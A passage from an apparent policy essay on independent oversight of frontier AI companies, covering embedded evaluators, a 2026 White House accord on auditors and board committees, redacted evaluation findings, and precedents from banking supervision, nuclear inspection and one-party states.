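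The list of approved staff is a serious weakness. If a developer approves one employee in twenty, even if it chooses them at random, and five people know about a flaw, the chance that any of them is on the list is about 23%. The others can still come forward, but only in a way that tells the company who they are, which makes it an internal channel for them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which OpenAI would presumably rather avoid.

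Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

Anthropic has likened its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. A bank can't choose its inspectors, send them home or black out parts of their findings. Even so, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The law kept the warnings confidential, so depositors couldn't react to them, and the Federal Reserve had not made the bank fix the problems.

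### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement to four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them as controls that track what models do, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor that checks that they work, and an independent board committee that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the faults. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

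A board committee that receives an auditor's report could, in principle, address the problem seen at Chernobyl in 1979, when the ministry investigated itself and nobody followed up. The committee would hear from someone other than the accused and would have a duty to follow up. But the company hires the auditor, and the directors who receive the report may want the same product launch as the managers do.

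The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment | Made | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators with employee-like access | September | METR inside since October; others on narrower terms |
| OpenAI: the same | September | Four assessors signed up in November, with restricted access |
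| Accord: outside auditor | 29 September | Companies to hire one by 31 December |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | 29 September | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: independent board committee | 29 September | Companies "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A leader could easily escape these arrangements by letting the evaluators' contracts lapse, narrowing the next assessment or choosing a friendlier auditor. He would risk only embarrassment, and not even that if the public didn't know about the program.

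### Publishing the finding without the recipe

METR's first months inside Anthropic show what an outsider can publish when most of the evidence is secret. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

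A measure of how much AI speeds up research can serve as a warning, but it is also a commercial secret. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss, but they know which evidence that is. For a 2025 review, METR had also received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report, so it could comment on what the company had cut. SB 53 adopts part of this idea by requiring large developers to describe and justify any redactions in the safety documents they publish, and to keep the full text for five years.

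A reviewer with this much access can also disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for example, that a staff survey the company relied on was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence about overall risk.

Regular public reporting is possible even for a weapons program. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board write weekly reports from the weapons sites that describe spills, failed alarms and overdue repairs without revealing how a weapon works. An AI program could similarly publish how many serious safety objections staff had raised, how many remained open after 90 days, and whether the outside reviewers agreed with the decision to go ahead. These numbers would not help a rival build anything. If they were due on a fixed date, a missing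 report would alert people. Publishing them would help with the fifth step by making it awkward for a leader to do nothing, and would raise q for everyone below him. He could falsify the numbers, but he would need the reviewers to keep quiet.

### Inspectors from abroad

Foreign inspectors don't owe their careers to anyone in the country they visit, so their independence is hard to corrupt, but their access can be limited. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre. They went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material and found the declared uranium in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. The agency later drew up an agreement that gives it wider access, but each country decides whether to sign.

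Governments have accepted more outside scrutiny when they got the same in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors counted missiles and had no reason to check whether they were safe. Inspectors of a secret AI program could likewise count chips or measure electricity use without seeing a model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project develop such methods, including controls built into the chips. These methods would help verify a treaty, but they wouldn't detect a warning sign such as an odd log noticed by an engineer.

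The World Association of Nuclear Operators comes closer to finding faults. Operators from East and West founded it in Moscow in 1989, after Chernobyl, and it sends engineers from one country to examine plants in another. It keeps their reports confidential, which lets managers admit problems to foreigners. Companies and ministries join because an accident anywhere damages all of them. AI developers have begun to discover that they share this kind of risk, but unlike Russian and American power stations, they also compete for customers.

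### What a one-party state could adopt

Many of these arrangements don't require a democracy, as long as the leader wants the truth, and communist states have already built some of them.

| Arrangement | Closest precedent under one-party rule | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers | Chinese party discipline inspectors stationed in ministries, answering to the party's central commission | Technical expertise |
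| Rival laboratory | The second Soviet weapons laboratory, 1955 | A reward for finding faults |
| Protected reporting | China's 2025 law protecting people who report outbreaks | Courts independent of the party |
| Embedded outside evaluators | None close | Organisations that the party does not control |
| Published findings | The Soviet account of Chernobyl given in Vienna | A press free to ask what was missing |
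| Foreign inspection | American inspectors at Votkinsk; IAEA safety teams at Chinese nuclear plants | A right to enter uninvited |

The leader could fix the first two gaps with money and an order. He could staff an inspectorate with AI researchers and pay a second laboratory for each confirmed fault it finds in the first one's models. That would repair much of steps one to four for dangers he is willing to hear about.

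A ruler can't easily protect inspectors from himself. If he has staked his reputation on the program, they have no one else to report to. In principle, they could report to the whole Politburo at once, much as CRITIC messages reached all their recipients together. A party could do this without giving up its monopoly of power, and it would stop one man from suppressing a warning. But it would also give the ruler's colleagues evidence against him. Zhivkov's colleagues used the security services' reports to overthrow him, and a ruler who remembers that has a good reason to keep the reports to himself.

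Foreign inspectors are an unusual exception because they report to an audience the state doesn't control. A one-party state can admit them without allowing any independent body at home. But it can also keep them out of the building that matters or expel them, and only other governments can penalize it for doing so.

Democracies have the other institutions, but secrecy can weaken those too. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to give the court its accident report, claiming it would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When a daughter of one of the engineers obtained a copy in 2000, she found nothing about how the secret equipment worked. The report described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make modifications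 meant to prevent such fires. American judges still rely on the 1953 ruling when the government asks them to keep evidence secret, so an engineer dismissed from a classified AI program might never get to prove why. Congress is a better place for her to go, because its members can read the secret file and cut off the program's money.
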